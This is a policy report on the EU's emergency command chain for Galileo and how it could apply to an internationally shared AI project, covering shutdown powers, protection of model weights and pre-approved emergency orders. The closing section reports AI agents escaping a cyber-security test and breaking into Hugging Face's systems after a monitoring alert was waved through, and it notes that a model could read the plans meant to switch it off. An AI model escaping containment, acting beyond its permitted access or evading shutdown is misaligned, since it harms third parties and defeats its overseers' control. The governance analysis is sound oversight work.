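An order is harder to end once the Council has confirmed it than while it is provisional. A confirmed order with no end date stays in force until the Council changes it, and if changing it also requires unanimity, a single government that favours the order can keep it in force for years. A minister who has doubts about an order should therefore worry more about confirming it than about letting it expire, and should insist on an end date before voting for it.

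### Whether she can issue the same order again

On day 28 of the example, with the Council still divided, the High Representative might want to issue an identical order for another four weeks. Article 4 does not forbid it. She can act when urgency requires it "before the Council has taken a decision". A deadlocked Council has not taken one, and the danger is as urgent as it was on the first night if the counterfeit signals are still being broadcast.

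Article 4 provides that the High Representative's instructions expire after four weeks "in any event", and those words would mean little if she could renew them indefinitely. The preamble also suggests that she cannot. It gives her the power when circumstances do not allow the Council to decide, but ministers who have met several times and disagreed had the opportunity to decide. They were stopped by a veto, which the ordinary procedure allows.

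The second argument is stronger, at least when the new instruction copies the old one. But if the facts changed, for example because a second receiver disappeared on day 30, the High Representative would face a new emergency and could issue a new instruction, even one with similar contents. A revocation would bind her more tightly than a deadlock, because the treaties make her responsible for carrying out the Council's decisions. She could hardly reissue an instruction the day after the Council had revoked it.

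The High Representative may amend an instruction whenever appropriate. If each amendment counted as a new instruction, a small change on day 27 would restart the four-week period. The natural reading is that the period runs from when she first issued the instruction.

If she tried it anyway, EUSPA's executive director would receive an order that looked like the last one, perhaps during an attack. The 2021 Council Decision contains no procedure for asking whether such an order is valid.

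A single provisional instruction cannot explain the delays to Copernicus images around Gaza, which reportedly lasted from March 2026 into the autumn, far longer than the limit allows. The Commission and EUSPA did not clarify whether the Gulf of Oman delay was the first of its kind, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Euractiv.

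### Where the four-week limit came from

In 2004, the Council of the European Union first allowed the High Representative to issue urgent instructions in "exceptional cases". The Council could modify these instructions but did not have to, and nothing made them expire. If the governments disagreed about an instruction, one of them could have kept it in force permanently. The limit on this power was added later.

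In 2014, the Council of the European Union added the four-week period, the word "provisional" and the duty of constant review. The 2021 text kept all three.

| Point | 2004 Joint Action | 2014 Decision | 2021 Council Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she may act | Exceptional cases that require immediate action | When urgency requires action before the Council decides | Same as 2014 |
| Who may issue the order for her | Not mentioned | The EEAS's top official or a deputy | The EEAS's Secretary-General |
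| What the Council does | May modify the order | Must confirm, modify or revoke it as soon as possible | Same as 2014 |
| Her duty to review the order | None | Constant | Constant |
| Time limit | None | Four weeks | Four weeks |

The change in the High Representative's job between 2004 and 2014 may explain the additions. The High Representative was no longer the Council's secretary-general and now also belonged to the Commission, so some governments may have wanted more control over the post. Galileo was also about to enter service, so a careless order could now do real damage.

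The 2026 decision appears to change how the time limit works. Under the 2021 text, the order expires at the deadline. According to The Brussels Times' summary of the new rules, the High Representative can adopt a "provisional EU response", which the Council must confirm, modify or revoke within four weeks. The summary does not mention what happens if the Council fails to do so.

The outcome of a deadlock depends on whether the new decision still makes the response expire. If it does, little has changed. If it does not, a government that liked the response could block every vote, and the response might continue while the Council breached its own deadline, much as it could have under the 2004 text.

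The new power is also wider, covering threats to a member state's territory or its own space systems. The response can use the tools of the common foreign and security policy as well as instructions to an operator. A mistake by the High Representative could therefore affect more than the EU's own satellites.

### Her dependence on the governments

The national leaders in the European Council appoint the High Representative with the agreement of the Commission president. The appointment needs a qualified majority of at least 20 states with 65% of the population, so no single government can veto it. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, voted against Kaja Kallas in 2024, but the other leaders appointed Kallas anyway.

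The leaders can dismiss the High Representative in the same way. If revoking a provisional instruction takes unanimity, 20 governments could remove her but not cancel her order, though they could choose a successor who would revoke it on the first day. No one would dismiss her just to shorten an order with three weeks left to run, but she needs these governments for everything else she does. If most of them asked her privately to withdraw an order, she would probably do it.

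The European Parliament has less influence. It votes on each new Commission as a whole, including the High Representative, and can force the Commission out by a motion of censure passed with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The High Representative would then resign only from her duties in the Commission. Her power to instruct EUSPA comes from her foreign policy role, so she would keep it until the national leaders replaced her.

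The Parliament can question the High Representative, make recommendations and hold debates, and the treaties require her to consult it regularly on the main foreign policy choices. A provisional instruction would usually be secret and over within a month. A few members of the Parliament can see some classified Council documents but cannot discuss them in public. The Parliament is more likely to learn of an instruction from pilots or researchers who notice a change in the signal than from the High Representative.

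### What the judges can review

The EU treaties exclude most foreign policy decisions from review by the Court of Justice. The Court can enforce the boundary between foreign policy and ordinary EU law, and it can review sanctions against individuals and companies. Until recently, it was unclear how much else it could review.

The Court gave a fuller answer on 10 September 2024 in *KS and KD*. The two applicants had lost close relatives in the 1999 killings and disappearances in Kosovo. They sought damages from the EU because Eulex, its police and justice mission there, had failed to investigate the crimes properly. A lower court had dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

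The Court of Justice held that it may not review acts directly related to political or strategic choices in foreign policy, but may review other acts, including for alleged breaches of fundamental rights by the EU. It could therefore examine how Eulex hired its staff and whether complainants could get legal aid, but not the decision to end the mission's power to investigate crimes, which was a political choice.

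The judgment probably protects the High Representative's main decision in a Galileo case, because deciding whether counterfeit signals in the Baltic justify cutting off State A's navy is a strategic choice. State A might do better to complain that she failed to inform the Council, or that she left the order in place after the danger had passed, though the second complaint would lead the judges back towards assessing how serious the danger was.

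State A's clearest case rests on the expiry date. If EUSPA went on withholding keys on day 29 with no new order, it would be breaking the 2011 access Decision, which is ordinary EU law and fully open to review. The judges would only have to check that the order had expired. If the High Representative had reissued the order, they would first have to decide whether she had the power to do so, and they might hold that a question about the limits of her legal power is not a strategic choice. *KS and KD* makes that argument possible but does not guarantee that it would succeed.

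An annulment case would also be too slow to stop the order, because such cases usually take more than a year and the order would lapse long before judgment. The Court's president can suspend an act within days, but would hesitate to do so when faced with a claim of imminent danger and classified evidence. A later ruling could still help someone seeking compensation, such as a ferry company whose ship ran aground after the signal changed.

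The 2026 decision lets the High Representative propose targeted sanctions against people who attack EU satellites, and the treaties allow anyone on a sanctions list to challenge their listing in court. A company accused of jamming Galileo could therefore make the Council show its reasons. A ferry company that lost the signal may find it harder to get to court, because it would first have to persuade the judges that they could hear its case.

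## From an instruction to the satellites

In the invented case of the stolen receiver, the High Representative gives EUSPA her order at 04:15. Before the order can take effect, the agency's security centre, the GSMC, must work out the technical steps. For many kinds of order, staff at a control centre in Germany or Italy must then change what the satellites broadcast. An instruction from the Council goes through the same steps.

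### The operator's duty to obey

EUSPA's duty comes from the EU's 2021 space regulation, which gave the agency its present form. According to the preamble to the 2021 Council Decision, the agency must run the GSMC in line with the instructions, and its executive director must ensure that it can respond to them. The director's duty dates from 2014, when a regulation gave it to the head of EUSPA's predecessor, as the Council of the European Union noted that year.

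The director, Rodrigo da Costa, therefore has a duty to prepare for instructions that may never come. He needs staff on shift who know whom to contact, secure lines to Brussels and the national authorities, and contracts that require companies to act even at night.

EUSPA has no right to refuse an instruction. In the ordinary procedure it can object beforehand, when it advises the High Representative on the likely effects, but in an emergency she may skip that step. The 2021 Council Decision gives the agency no power to suspend an instruction while it asks questions. The agency's Administrative Board, through which the member states and the Commission supervise it, has no say either.

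The argument for this strictness is that 27 governments have already debated the order, and an operator free to reconsider it would in effect hold another veto. The drawback is that the people who best understand the system have the least say when an order is hurried and most likely to contain a mistake. A sensible director would call the High Representative, who can amend a provisional instruction within minutes. An order from the Council would be harder to correct because the governments would have to meet again.

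### Inside the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre

The GSMC connects the Council, the High Representative, the national PRS authorities and the control centres. It has monitored Galileo around the clock since 2016. In its report for 2025, EUSPA (2026) listed the documents that the centre must produce when it handles an instruction, including a notification, an assessment report, a report on how it carried out the instruction, and an acknowledgement of any cancellation.

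The acknowledgement covers only cancellation. A provisional instruction also lapses automatically after four weeks, so the centre's staff have to track its expiry date as well as their messages.

Which bodies have to act depends on the instruction. The EU keeps the procedures secret, so the table below is inferred from each body's publicly known tasks.

| Order | Who probably has to act |
|---|---|
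| Withhold new PRS keys from one state | The GSMC, with effect from the next change of keys |
| Replace every PRS key at once | The GSMC, the control centres and all the national authorities |
| Degrade or stop the open signals | The control centres, at the GSMC's request |
| Disconnect a ground station after a break-in | The GSMC, the control centres and the state where the station stands |

Cutting off one state is the most politically contentious of these orders, but it would involve the fewest people. Replacing every key is much less controversial but needs competent work in every country that uses the signal. An authority that was slow to replace its keys would leave its own country's navy without the PRS.

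Instructions go to EUSPA and to bodies that monitor security, not to the contractors at the control centres, so EUSPA has to rely on its contracts to make a company's engineers carry out an order. Member states must name contact points for emergencies, which may be individuals or organisations and matter most in countries that host a Galileo site.

### Operational procedures and predefined instructions

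Article 5 of the 2021 Council Decision requires written procedures for all this. Once a committee of member states finds a system or service security-sensitive, the High Representative has a year to draft the procedures, with help from experts from the member states, the Commission and EUSPA. The Political and Security Committee, made up of ambassadors from the 27 member states, then approves them.

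Galileo already had procedures under the 2014 rules, and the 2021 text kept them in force until new ones were ready. The other parts of the space programme had none. In May 2022 the EEAS expected to finish updating the Galileo arrangement and extend it to them by the end of that year. The decision the governments adopted in September 2026 will need a similar transitional provision if its procedures are not ready.

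The High Representative must review the procedures at least every two years, and whenever a member state asks. The review has to draw on the lessons of a yearly exercise, and the ambassadors approve the result again. She must also brief them on progress at least once a year. This review cycle is shorter than the one for the Decision, which the Council should have reviewed by May 2024.

The procedures "may include predefined instructions". Such an instruction might tell EUSPA to replace the keys of certain user groups after a suspected theft, with the groups and the time to be filled in when it is used. Before any emergency, EUSPA could calculate the side effects, engineers could rehearse the steps, and most of the impact assessment that the Council needs could be ready. Governments might also agree more easily to a general text while none of them knows whom it will affect.

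The wording leaves some doubt about whether anyone must still make a decision when the foreseen threat appears. Article 5 describes these orders as "to be implemented by the Agency", and a government could argue that the ambassadors' approval is enough for the GSMC to act immediately, which would be the fastest system.

The better reading is that a predefined instruction saves drafting time but does not replace the decision to issue it. Article 3 reserves ordinary instructions to the Council, acting unanimously, and Article 4 reserves urgent ones to the High Representative. Neither article has an exception for orders prepared in advance. The EU treaties also let the Council delegate decisions to the ambassadors' committee, but only for the duration of a crisis management operation, which seems too narrow to cover a standing permission to alter Galileo.

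Preparation also has a drawback. Officials base the procedures on the threats in Galileo's security documents, and an attacker may do something those documents do not foresee. In a crisis, officials will be tempted to use the nearest prepared order even if it fits badly. Replacing all keys, for instance, would not stop an intruder who can read the new ones.

### The yearly exercises

The EU rehearses the chain in the Space Threat Response Architecture exercises. The EEAS organises them at its Brussels headquarters with the Commission and EUSPA. The 2022 exercise was the fourth, so the series began before the 2021 Council Decision required one every year.

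| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10–13 May | 6–10 March, with ambassadors on 15 March | 4–13 March |
| Trigger | An attack on an EU space asset, in a scenario taken from the French exercise AsterX | A cyber-security incident affecting Galileo | Attacks on EU satellites as part of a hybrid campaign |
| Participants | From the GSMC up to the High Representative and the Council | The same, plus national chains of command in Italy and Spain | The same institutions, plus EU intelligence analysts and the EU Satellite Centre |
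| Ambassadors' discussion | None reported | An incident affecting an EU satellite | Who was responsible, and how the EU should react |

Italy hosts the Fucino control centre and Spain hosts the second GSMC site. According to the EEAS, both governments brought in national teams in 2023 to investigate the computers and protect the buildings. EUSPA has no police or soldiers to send to the sites it runs.

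The 2024 exercise focused more on finding out who was responsible. Some member states contributed their own data on objects in orbit, and the ambassadors discussed the EU treaty clause that obliges members to help a state facing armed aggression on its territory. A missile strike on Fucino would clearly qualify, but it is less clear that an attack on a satellite 23,000 km up would.

The EEAS has published almost nothing about the results. Its notices list the participants and the theme, and in 2024 it concluded that the exercise had helped to build a common strategic approach. The notices do not include the time between the first alert and an order, the mistakes, or the resulting changes to procedures. Secrecy explains much of this, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how useful the exercises are. There seems to be no public account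 of an exercise after 2024.

The notices cover detecting an incident, sharing information and preparing a political response, but none mentions a control centre carrying out an order. Engineers could practise that step without disturbing anyone, because Galileo has a validation system separate from the operational one, but it is not publicly known whether they do.

EUSPA tests some of the links more often. During 2025 the GSMC ran bi-monthly tests of the incident-response network with member states, and it chaired four meetings of a group that coordinates security operations with them. It is also supposed to rehearse its contingency plans for the PRS, but EUSPA classifies the results. The strongest public evidence that a link works is the handover between the French and Spanish sites in October 2025.

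### Has anyone used the power on Galileo?

No instruction about Galileo is publicly known. EUSPA reported that the GSMC's crisis management arrangements were "not formally activated in 2025", which does not rule out informal preparations. This is the only official statement about a particular year. For other years, the lack of any announcement is weak evidence that no instruction was given, because the public would not be able to see a change to one state's keys.

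The Gulf of Oman instruction of July 2026 did not test this chain either, because the Council sent it to the Commission.

### The outage of July 2019

The people and equipment at the lower end of the chain have been severely tested in public only once, by accident. On 10 July 2019, a fault in the ground system during an upgrade stopped Galileo's navigation and timing services. The fault affected both control centres, according to DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre, which hosts one of them at Oberpfaffenhofen. Service resumed on 18 July.

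The satellites were working normally. Computers on the ground track every satellite and send up the orbit and clock data it broadcasts, sometimes several times an hour. When the computers stop, the last data sent slowly become inaccurate.

Hubert, who runs a project that monitors navigation satellites, reconstructed the failure in *The July Galileo Outage* from slides shown at a conference in Florida. The slides listed four things that had gone wrong together: the backup was unavailable, staff had mishandled new equipment during the upgrade, Galileo's reference time had developed an anomaly, and the timing system was in an unusual configuration. By the time engineers understood the problem, they had lost track of the satellites' exact orbits and clocks and had to calculate them from scratch.

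This takes days because an orbit error and a clock error look alike. For a station on the ground, the error in the measured distance to a satellite is roughly

r = e − c·d

where e is how much further away the satellite is than predicted, c is the speed of light and d is how far the satellite's clock runs ahead. If the clock is 3 billionths of a second behind, r is about 0.9 metres, the same as if the clock were right and the satellite 0.9 metres too far away. More stations help less than one might expect. Seen from a satellite's height, every point on Earth lies within about 12 degrees of straight down, so a satellite that is too high produces almost the same error everywhere. The computers have to follow the satellites for some time until the two causes separate, because an orbit error changes as the satellite moves in a way that a clock error does not.

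An instruction that interrupted these calculations might leave Galileo unusable for days, even if revoking it took only a minute. The PRS would probably suffer too, since it depends on the same satellites and clocks, and encryption does not protect against bad orbit data.

Galileo's published commitments allowed for such a failure. Hubert pointed out that during the "initial services" phase the EU promised an availability of only 77%. Over 30 days, this permits

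(1 − 0.77) × 30 = 6.9 days

without service. The United States had set a different standard three years earlier. When a ground error corrupted GPS data in January 2016, operators fixed it within six hours, and the US Air Force published a full explanation the next day, as Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* recalled. In Galileo's case only the Commission was allowed to speak in public, and Hubert considered it the body worst placed to do so because it was so far from operations.

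### What the inquiry found

The Commission appointed an independent inquiry board, which reported on 4 November 2019. According to de Selding, in *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*, the board blamed faulty installation and the mishandling of equipment that staff had installed temporarily for the upgrade. Its findings were much broader than the explanation of a senior Commission official, who had reportedly attributed the outage to one person's mistake. The European Parliament's *Resolution (EU) 2021/1618* (2021) lists the organisation and management of Galileo, human factors and a complex, non-standard configuration among the root causes.

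The findings on organisation bear most directly on a crisis order. Hansens reported in *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board* that the experts found "too many cooks in the kitchen" and an unclear chain of command. According to an unnamed source, when a repair was needed, the European GNSS Agency, which EUSPA later replaced, called ESA, which asked the Commission for permission and consulted its own engineers before giving the agency approval. The board wanted the agency to have "full autonomy and authority" over all aspects of providing the services.

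Thierry Breton, by then the EU's internal market commissioner, largely agreed. Hansens reported in *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order* that Breton admitted to some "panic" during the incident and conceded that those involved had not known exactly "who was doing what".

A Council instruction would have avoided some of this confusion, because the rules already named the agency as its recipient and did not require permission from ESA or the Commission. But the agency's staff would still have lacked the knowledge that ESA's engineers had, and would have wanted to ask ESA whether an untried order was safe. This is a good reason to prepare instructions in advance, when there is time to ask.

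The public does not know who mishandled the equipment or for whom they worked, because the Commission published a summary but not the detailed analysis. Spaceopal's *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) stated that the inquiry had not held the company, which operated Galileo's services, responsible for the mistake.

The Commission drew up an action plan with the agency and ESA and intended to present it to member states that December, according to Agence Europe's *Bienkowska confirms imminent readiness of action plan to implement recommendations* (2019). The Security Accreditation Board also examined the outages of 2018 and 2019 and made its own demands for improvements.

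Parliament's April 2021 resolution cites EU auditors who had found that the agency had very limited autonomy in practice and outsourced core tasks to companies on which it might come to depend. The auditors had also been asking since 2015 about the agency's business continuity plan, which sets out how to keep work going after a disaster. The agency approved the plan in May 2020, ten months after the outage.

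### Open audit findings and a "structural problem"

A break-in could damage the chain more than an accident, because an intruder might delay an order or read it before the GSMC acted on it. The Security Accreditation Board therefore commissions audits and simulated attacks. According to EUSPA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), the Board is independent of both the Commission and EUSPA's management.

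Its chair, Philippe Bertrand, said in EUSPA's report for 2025 that the Board was still tracking both the work to resolve the findings of a 2023 cyber audit and a plan to improve cyber-security monitoring at the GSMC. Both were meant to bring Galileo up to security rules that the programme had set in 2010 and 2017. He added that the Board had recommended that the Commission address "the structural problem affecting the developments and operations".

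He did not explain the phrase. It may refer to the division between the bodies that build Galileo's software and those that run it. In 2019 Hubert described how a fix seemed to pass from the original developer to ESA, then to the agency and finally to Spaceopal, which installed it. On this reading, a security flaw that everybody knows about can stay open for months because no single body can both write the fix and install it. But the Board might equally mean a shortage of staff or badly drafted contracts.

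The findings may not be alarming, since large systems normally have some open findings and the public does not know how serious these were. The Board also kept extending Galileo's authorisations in 2025, which it presumably would not have done if it had thought the system unsafe. But some findings from 2023 were still open about two years later, in a system that governments want to rely on in wartime. New equipment for managing known vulnerabilities at the GSMC was also only partly in place, with completion due in 2026.

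The PRS audits went better. During 2025 the programme demonstrated the required security features to national experts, and the Board closed its audit of the PRS system. The Board also closed a related audit of the connections to the PRS "with action", meaning some follow-up work remained. At the end of the year, testers simulated attacks on several parts of Galileo.

### The late start of the PRS

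The audits are among the conditions for declaring the PRS's Initial Operational Capability, the formal start of the service at a defined standard. The declaration has been delayed repeatedly, but the GSMC already manages access to a more limited initial version.

| When | What officials expected |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Operational use of the PRS that year |
| October 2025 | A declaration "within 2025" |
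| Late 2025 | A declaration in 2026, with some paperwork unfinished |
| 4 February 2026 | Security accreditation "soon" |
| Mid-2026 | The start "approaching" |
| 5 August 2026 | The start "upcoming" |

The October date comes from the plan that EUSPA's Administrative Board adopted that month, with eleven weeks of the year left. The June and February entries come from headlines in *Galileo PRS*, the trade site Space Intel Report's list of its own stories on the subject. In mid-October 2026 the list still included no report of a declaration, and there is no other public sign of one.

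If paperwork held up the declaration in 2025, as Wall reported, the delay had more to do with the institutions than the technology, though the open cyber findings were also part of the Board's preparations for the PRS. The delay lets EUSPA and the national authorities practise with keys and instructions before armies depend on the signal, but it also means that nobody yet knows how the chain performs under the pressure of a full service.

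### The reorganisation of July 2026

EUSPA reorganised itself from 1 July 2026, with its Administrative Board's approval. One stated aim was to strengthen the operational chain of command. A new Operations Department brings together the agency's real-time work. According to EUSPA, the department oversees round-the-clock services, security monitoring, business continuity and contact with government users. It also manages the day-to-day contracts with operators and may make operational decisions autonomously.

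This partly answers the inquiry's criticism of 2019, because one department now has both the staff who notice problems and the contracts with the companies that can fix them. However, EUSPA can delegate only the powers it has. The Commission still entrusts it with running Galileo under an agreement, and the new department cannot act alone where that agreement requires someone else's consent. In 2019, Hansens's source feared that the Commission would use a renewed agreement between the three bodies to keep the control that the law was meant to transfer.

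Putting services and security monitoring under one head also carries a risk, because the managers who must keep the signal running will supervise staff whose reports may lead the Council to restrict it. EUSPA has partly guarded against this by grouping its security authority with its inspectors and quality controllers, outside the Operations Department. The Security Accreditation Board remains separate.

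The change should save time at the start of an instruction. A duty officer in Brussels would have one department to call, and it could pass the order to the GSMC and the control centres without negotiating among several managers. The department cannot make political choices, such as whether to cut off a member state.

### The proposal for a new mandate

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the European Union Space Services Agency*, published on 7 April 2026, would rename EUSPA and give it a permanent law of its own, separate from the EU's seven-year budget cycle. The EU's contribution to the agency would rise from €525.7 million for 2021–2027 to €979.6 million for 2028–2034. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, and the regulation would apply from 1 January 2028.

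Under the proposal, the Administrative Board could declare a crisis at the executive director's request, to keep services running for government users. The director could then require staff to perform their duties. Member states could lend staff for up to two years to cover urgent needs, and the agency would have to ensure its contractors could keep working through a long disruption. A new deputy executive director would give the agency a second person with authority at the top, which would help if the director could not be reached when an order arrived.

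Under this proposal, the agency would declare a crisis to keep a service running, whereas a Council instruction may order it to restrict or stop that service. The Commission's explanation of the proposal does not cover how the two relate. An instruction should take precedence, because the agency must run its security centre in line with the Council's orders, but saying so explicitly would prevent arguments among staff in an emergency.

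The most contentious change concerns the Security Accreditation Board. In justified cases, the Commission could ask the Board to decide within three months, and if the Board missed the deadline, the law would treat that as approval. The Board would also have to base its decisions on information that the Commission had seen and been able to comment on.

The Board's main power is to withhold approval until others have fixed the problems its auditors found. If those repairs take two years, as some did after the 2023 audit, a three-month deadline puts pressure on the Board rather than on those responsible for the repairs. The Board could still protect itself by voting no before the deadline, and national experts who were unsure about a system would have good reason to do so. The Commission can argue, however, that one body should not be able to hold up a service by failing to decide, and many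 governments may sympathise after the delays to the PRS.

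## What the arrangement suggests for commanding a shared AI

The EU's 27 governments have agreed on how to give orders to Galileo, a system they own together. Some researchers want governments to build advanced AI the same way, with shared funding, access and control. Such a project would need someone with the authority to restrict or stop the AI in a crisis, and a way to make the order take effect.

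### Votes and emergencies in the existing proposals

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work at least as well as people. The consortium would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban that work everywhere else. Later proposals contain more detail on how members would vote.

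The research group Forethought took its model for governing AGI internationally from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members voted according to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

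Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the group calls a work in progress, adapts these rules to AI. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

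The two-thirds rule protects the allies less than it seems to. Votes follow shares in the project, and companies may buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% that Forethought reserves for later investors, the United States would have 52 of the 77 points that still carried votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The allies would then depend on the count of founders, which the draft treaty in the paper's appendix omits.

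Von der Leyen called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments run together near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then set out a plan in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). A board of government representatives would sit at the top, and an executive director would run daily business and could overrule the other directors.

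| | Galileo | "Intelsat for AGI" | "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 27 governments, one vote each | Countries, by their share in the project | Governments, partly by their investment |
| Major decisions | Pass if nobody votes against | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Weighted supermajority |
| Who runs the system | EUSPA and its contractors | One or more AI companies under contract | The institute's own directors |
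| Fast stop | High Representative, for up to four weeks | Switches in the computing centres, open to all founders | No separate procedure |

Neither Forethought paper mentions Galileo. The lawyers who compared six existing institutions for "CERN for AI", including CERN itself and the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC, did not include it either, so the comparison here is this report's own. In emergencies, Galileo is arguably a closer match for a shared AI than Intelsat, which was mainly a commercial network, while armed forces built their own satellites.

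### Guaranteed access with national choice of users

Every EU member state has a right to the PRS and chooses its own users without asking the others. States sharing an AI could easily choose their users the same way. France might give access to its hospitals and army, and Ireland only to its tax office, as long as both followed common security rules.

The first part is harder to copy because an AI model, unlike a broadcast, uses computing time for every request. If the project's centres could run 100,000 copies of a model at once and members wanted 150,000, a third of the demand would go unmet. A treaty could promise each member a share of the capacity, but not "unlimited" access. Members would also tend to want more than their share at the same time, for instance during a cyberattack on all of them.

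Using an AI also reveals more than using a navigation signal. A PRS receiver transmits nothing, so using it doesn't reveal where a submarine is or why its captain needs a position. A defence ministry that uses a shared model to check its war plans must send them to a computing centre, perhaps in another country. Governments would therefore press for copies of the model on their own machines, which would make it much harder to withdraw access later.

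The 2011 access Decision lets each member state decide how to use Galileo's encrypted signal, which is tolerable because a more accurate position rarely hurts the other members. A shared AI, however, could help one member's intelligence service break into another member's companies. The members would have to agree on which uses to forbid, and the operator could enforce those limits by inspecting requests, which Galileo's satellites cannot do. But closer inspection would make governments less willing to trust the operator with their secrets.

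The AI proposals are more generous to non-EU countries than the Galileo rules that led Britain to give up the PRS. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, with votes and access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. This makes sense for a project that needs British and Canadian researchers more than Galileo needed British satellite engineers. It also means that the Court of Justice would have no jurisdiction over some of the governments that keep the secrets.

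### Keys, copies and model weights

The GSMC, Galileo's security centre, can shut out a lost receiver by withholding its next key. This works only because the service is a stream that the operator continually renews.

An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds, are stored in files that can fit on a few hard disks. Anyone who has the weights in readable form and owns enough chips can run the model indefinitely without another key. Whether withholding keys works therefore depends on how members get access, and Petropoulos and colleagues would change the method of access as models became more dangerous.

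They would publish the weights of the least risky models, so nobody could withdraw them. They would license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, which could lose the licence but might keep a copy. The institute would keep the weights to itself only for the most dangerous models, and would answer requests from its own machines. It could then cut off a user at once, and more precisely than the GSMC can cut off a PRS receiver, because closing one account does not affect the others.

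Forethought would protect the weights by encrypting them and giving each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could read them. Cryptographers have a standard way to do this with a key, called secret sharing. The project would hide the key s in a random polynomial of degree five,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

calculated with whole numbers modulo a large prime, and give founder i the value f(i). Six values determine the polynomial and so reveal s = f(0). Five values fit every possible s equally well and reveal nothing. Any four founders could therefore keep the model locked by refusing their shares.

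The lock protects the model only while nobody is using it. The computers need the weights in readable form to run the model, and whoever controls those computers at the time could try to copy the weights. Chips with protected memory make this harder, but a government with physical possession of the machines and months to work on them might still succeed. If the centre needed six governments to approve every server restart, officials would soon automate the approvals, and anyone who could imitate a routine request could open the lock.

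A stolen copy of an AI model loses value as newer models overtake it, and the thief needs expensive chips to run it, but those limits might take a year to matter. The GSMC, by contrast, can make a stolen receiver useless from the next change of keys.

### Orders drafted in advance

The AI proposals come closest to Galileo in preparing for a crisis beforehand. The EU allows officials to draft and approve Galileo instructions before a threat appears. Petropoulos and colleagues want a "Responsible Governance Plan" in which governments approve in advance the triggers for changing how the institute is run. For example, if its models gained extreme abilities with both civilian and military uses, the institute might have to vet its staff more strictly. They expect such changes to come under great pressure, when nobody has time to design them well. A separate safety framework would tighten the rules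 on releasing and protecting a model once its skill in an area such as synthetic biology passed a set level.

Drafting instructions in advance would suit an AI project well. Engineers could rehearse a shutdown on one copy of a model while users worked with another. The EU's public accounts of its Galileo exercises include no such rehearsal.

The weak point is deciding when to use the emergency powers. Officials can recognise a jammed signal or a stolen receiver, but they learn what an AI can do only through tests, and a test may miss a skill that appears later in use. Someone jamming the signal from Kaliningrad cannot read the EU's classified procedures, but an AI that works inside the project may have access to documents describing what would get it switched off. The project would therefore have to keep its emergency plans, and the tests behind them, away from the models they concern.

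The better reading of the EU rules is that a person must still decide before EUSPA uses a prepared instruction. An AI project might accept automatic orders in some cases. If a test system contacts a computer outside its enclosure, software could halt the test without asking anyone, because an unnecessary halt would waste only a few hours of work. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on is more like degrading Galileo's open signals, which people also depend on, so it should need a human decision too.

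### One official acting first

The High Representative can give an urgent order for up to four weeks. An AI project could copy much of this arrangement, starting with the separation between the person who can give the order and the people who run the system.

Petropoulos and colleagues give the strongest position to the executive director, who would report to governments once a quarter. A director whose budget and reputation depend on a model is a poor choice for the only person who can stop it quickly, and three months is a long time to wait for a report if something looks wrong. The High Representative, by contrast, does not operate Galileo and loses nothing personally when a service stops.

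The four-week limit would cause trouble for a shared AI, because a suspect system ordered to stop would start again on day 29, even if investigators had not found out what went wrong and governments were still arguing. Galileo's signal also returns to normal when an order lapses, but in most disputes that is the safer outcome.

The project could reverse the rule and keep the system off until members vote to restart it. But if that vote had to be unanimous, one government could keep a project worth hundreds of billions shut down permanently. To avoid this, the project could lower the threshold over time, as Intelsat's deadlock rule did. Restarting the AI might require votes from six of the nine founders in the first 60 days, and five after that.

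A falling threshold works only if no country holds half the votes. Under Forethought's weighted shares, the United States alone would have a simple majority, so it could ignore its allies' worries and wait until day 61, when a simple majority would be enough. The threshold would therefore have to be based on the number of countries in favor rather than their shares.

The project would have to limit what the official may order. An instruction on Galileo can only change a navigation service, but an official could order an AI to attack a hostile network, and the members could not undo the attack by voting a week later. One person's emergency authority should extend to stopping the system, restricting it or cutting off a user, but not to giving it a new task.

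### What speed would have gained in July 2026

A break-in in the summer of 2026 gives a rough test of how much it helps to decide quickly. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, escaped from a cyber-security test at the American company OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

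| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents start to reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source and starts containing them |
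| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the family of models involved |
| 29 July | They find and shut down one more version |

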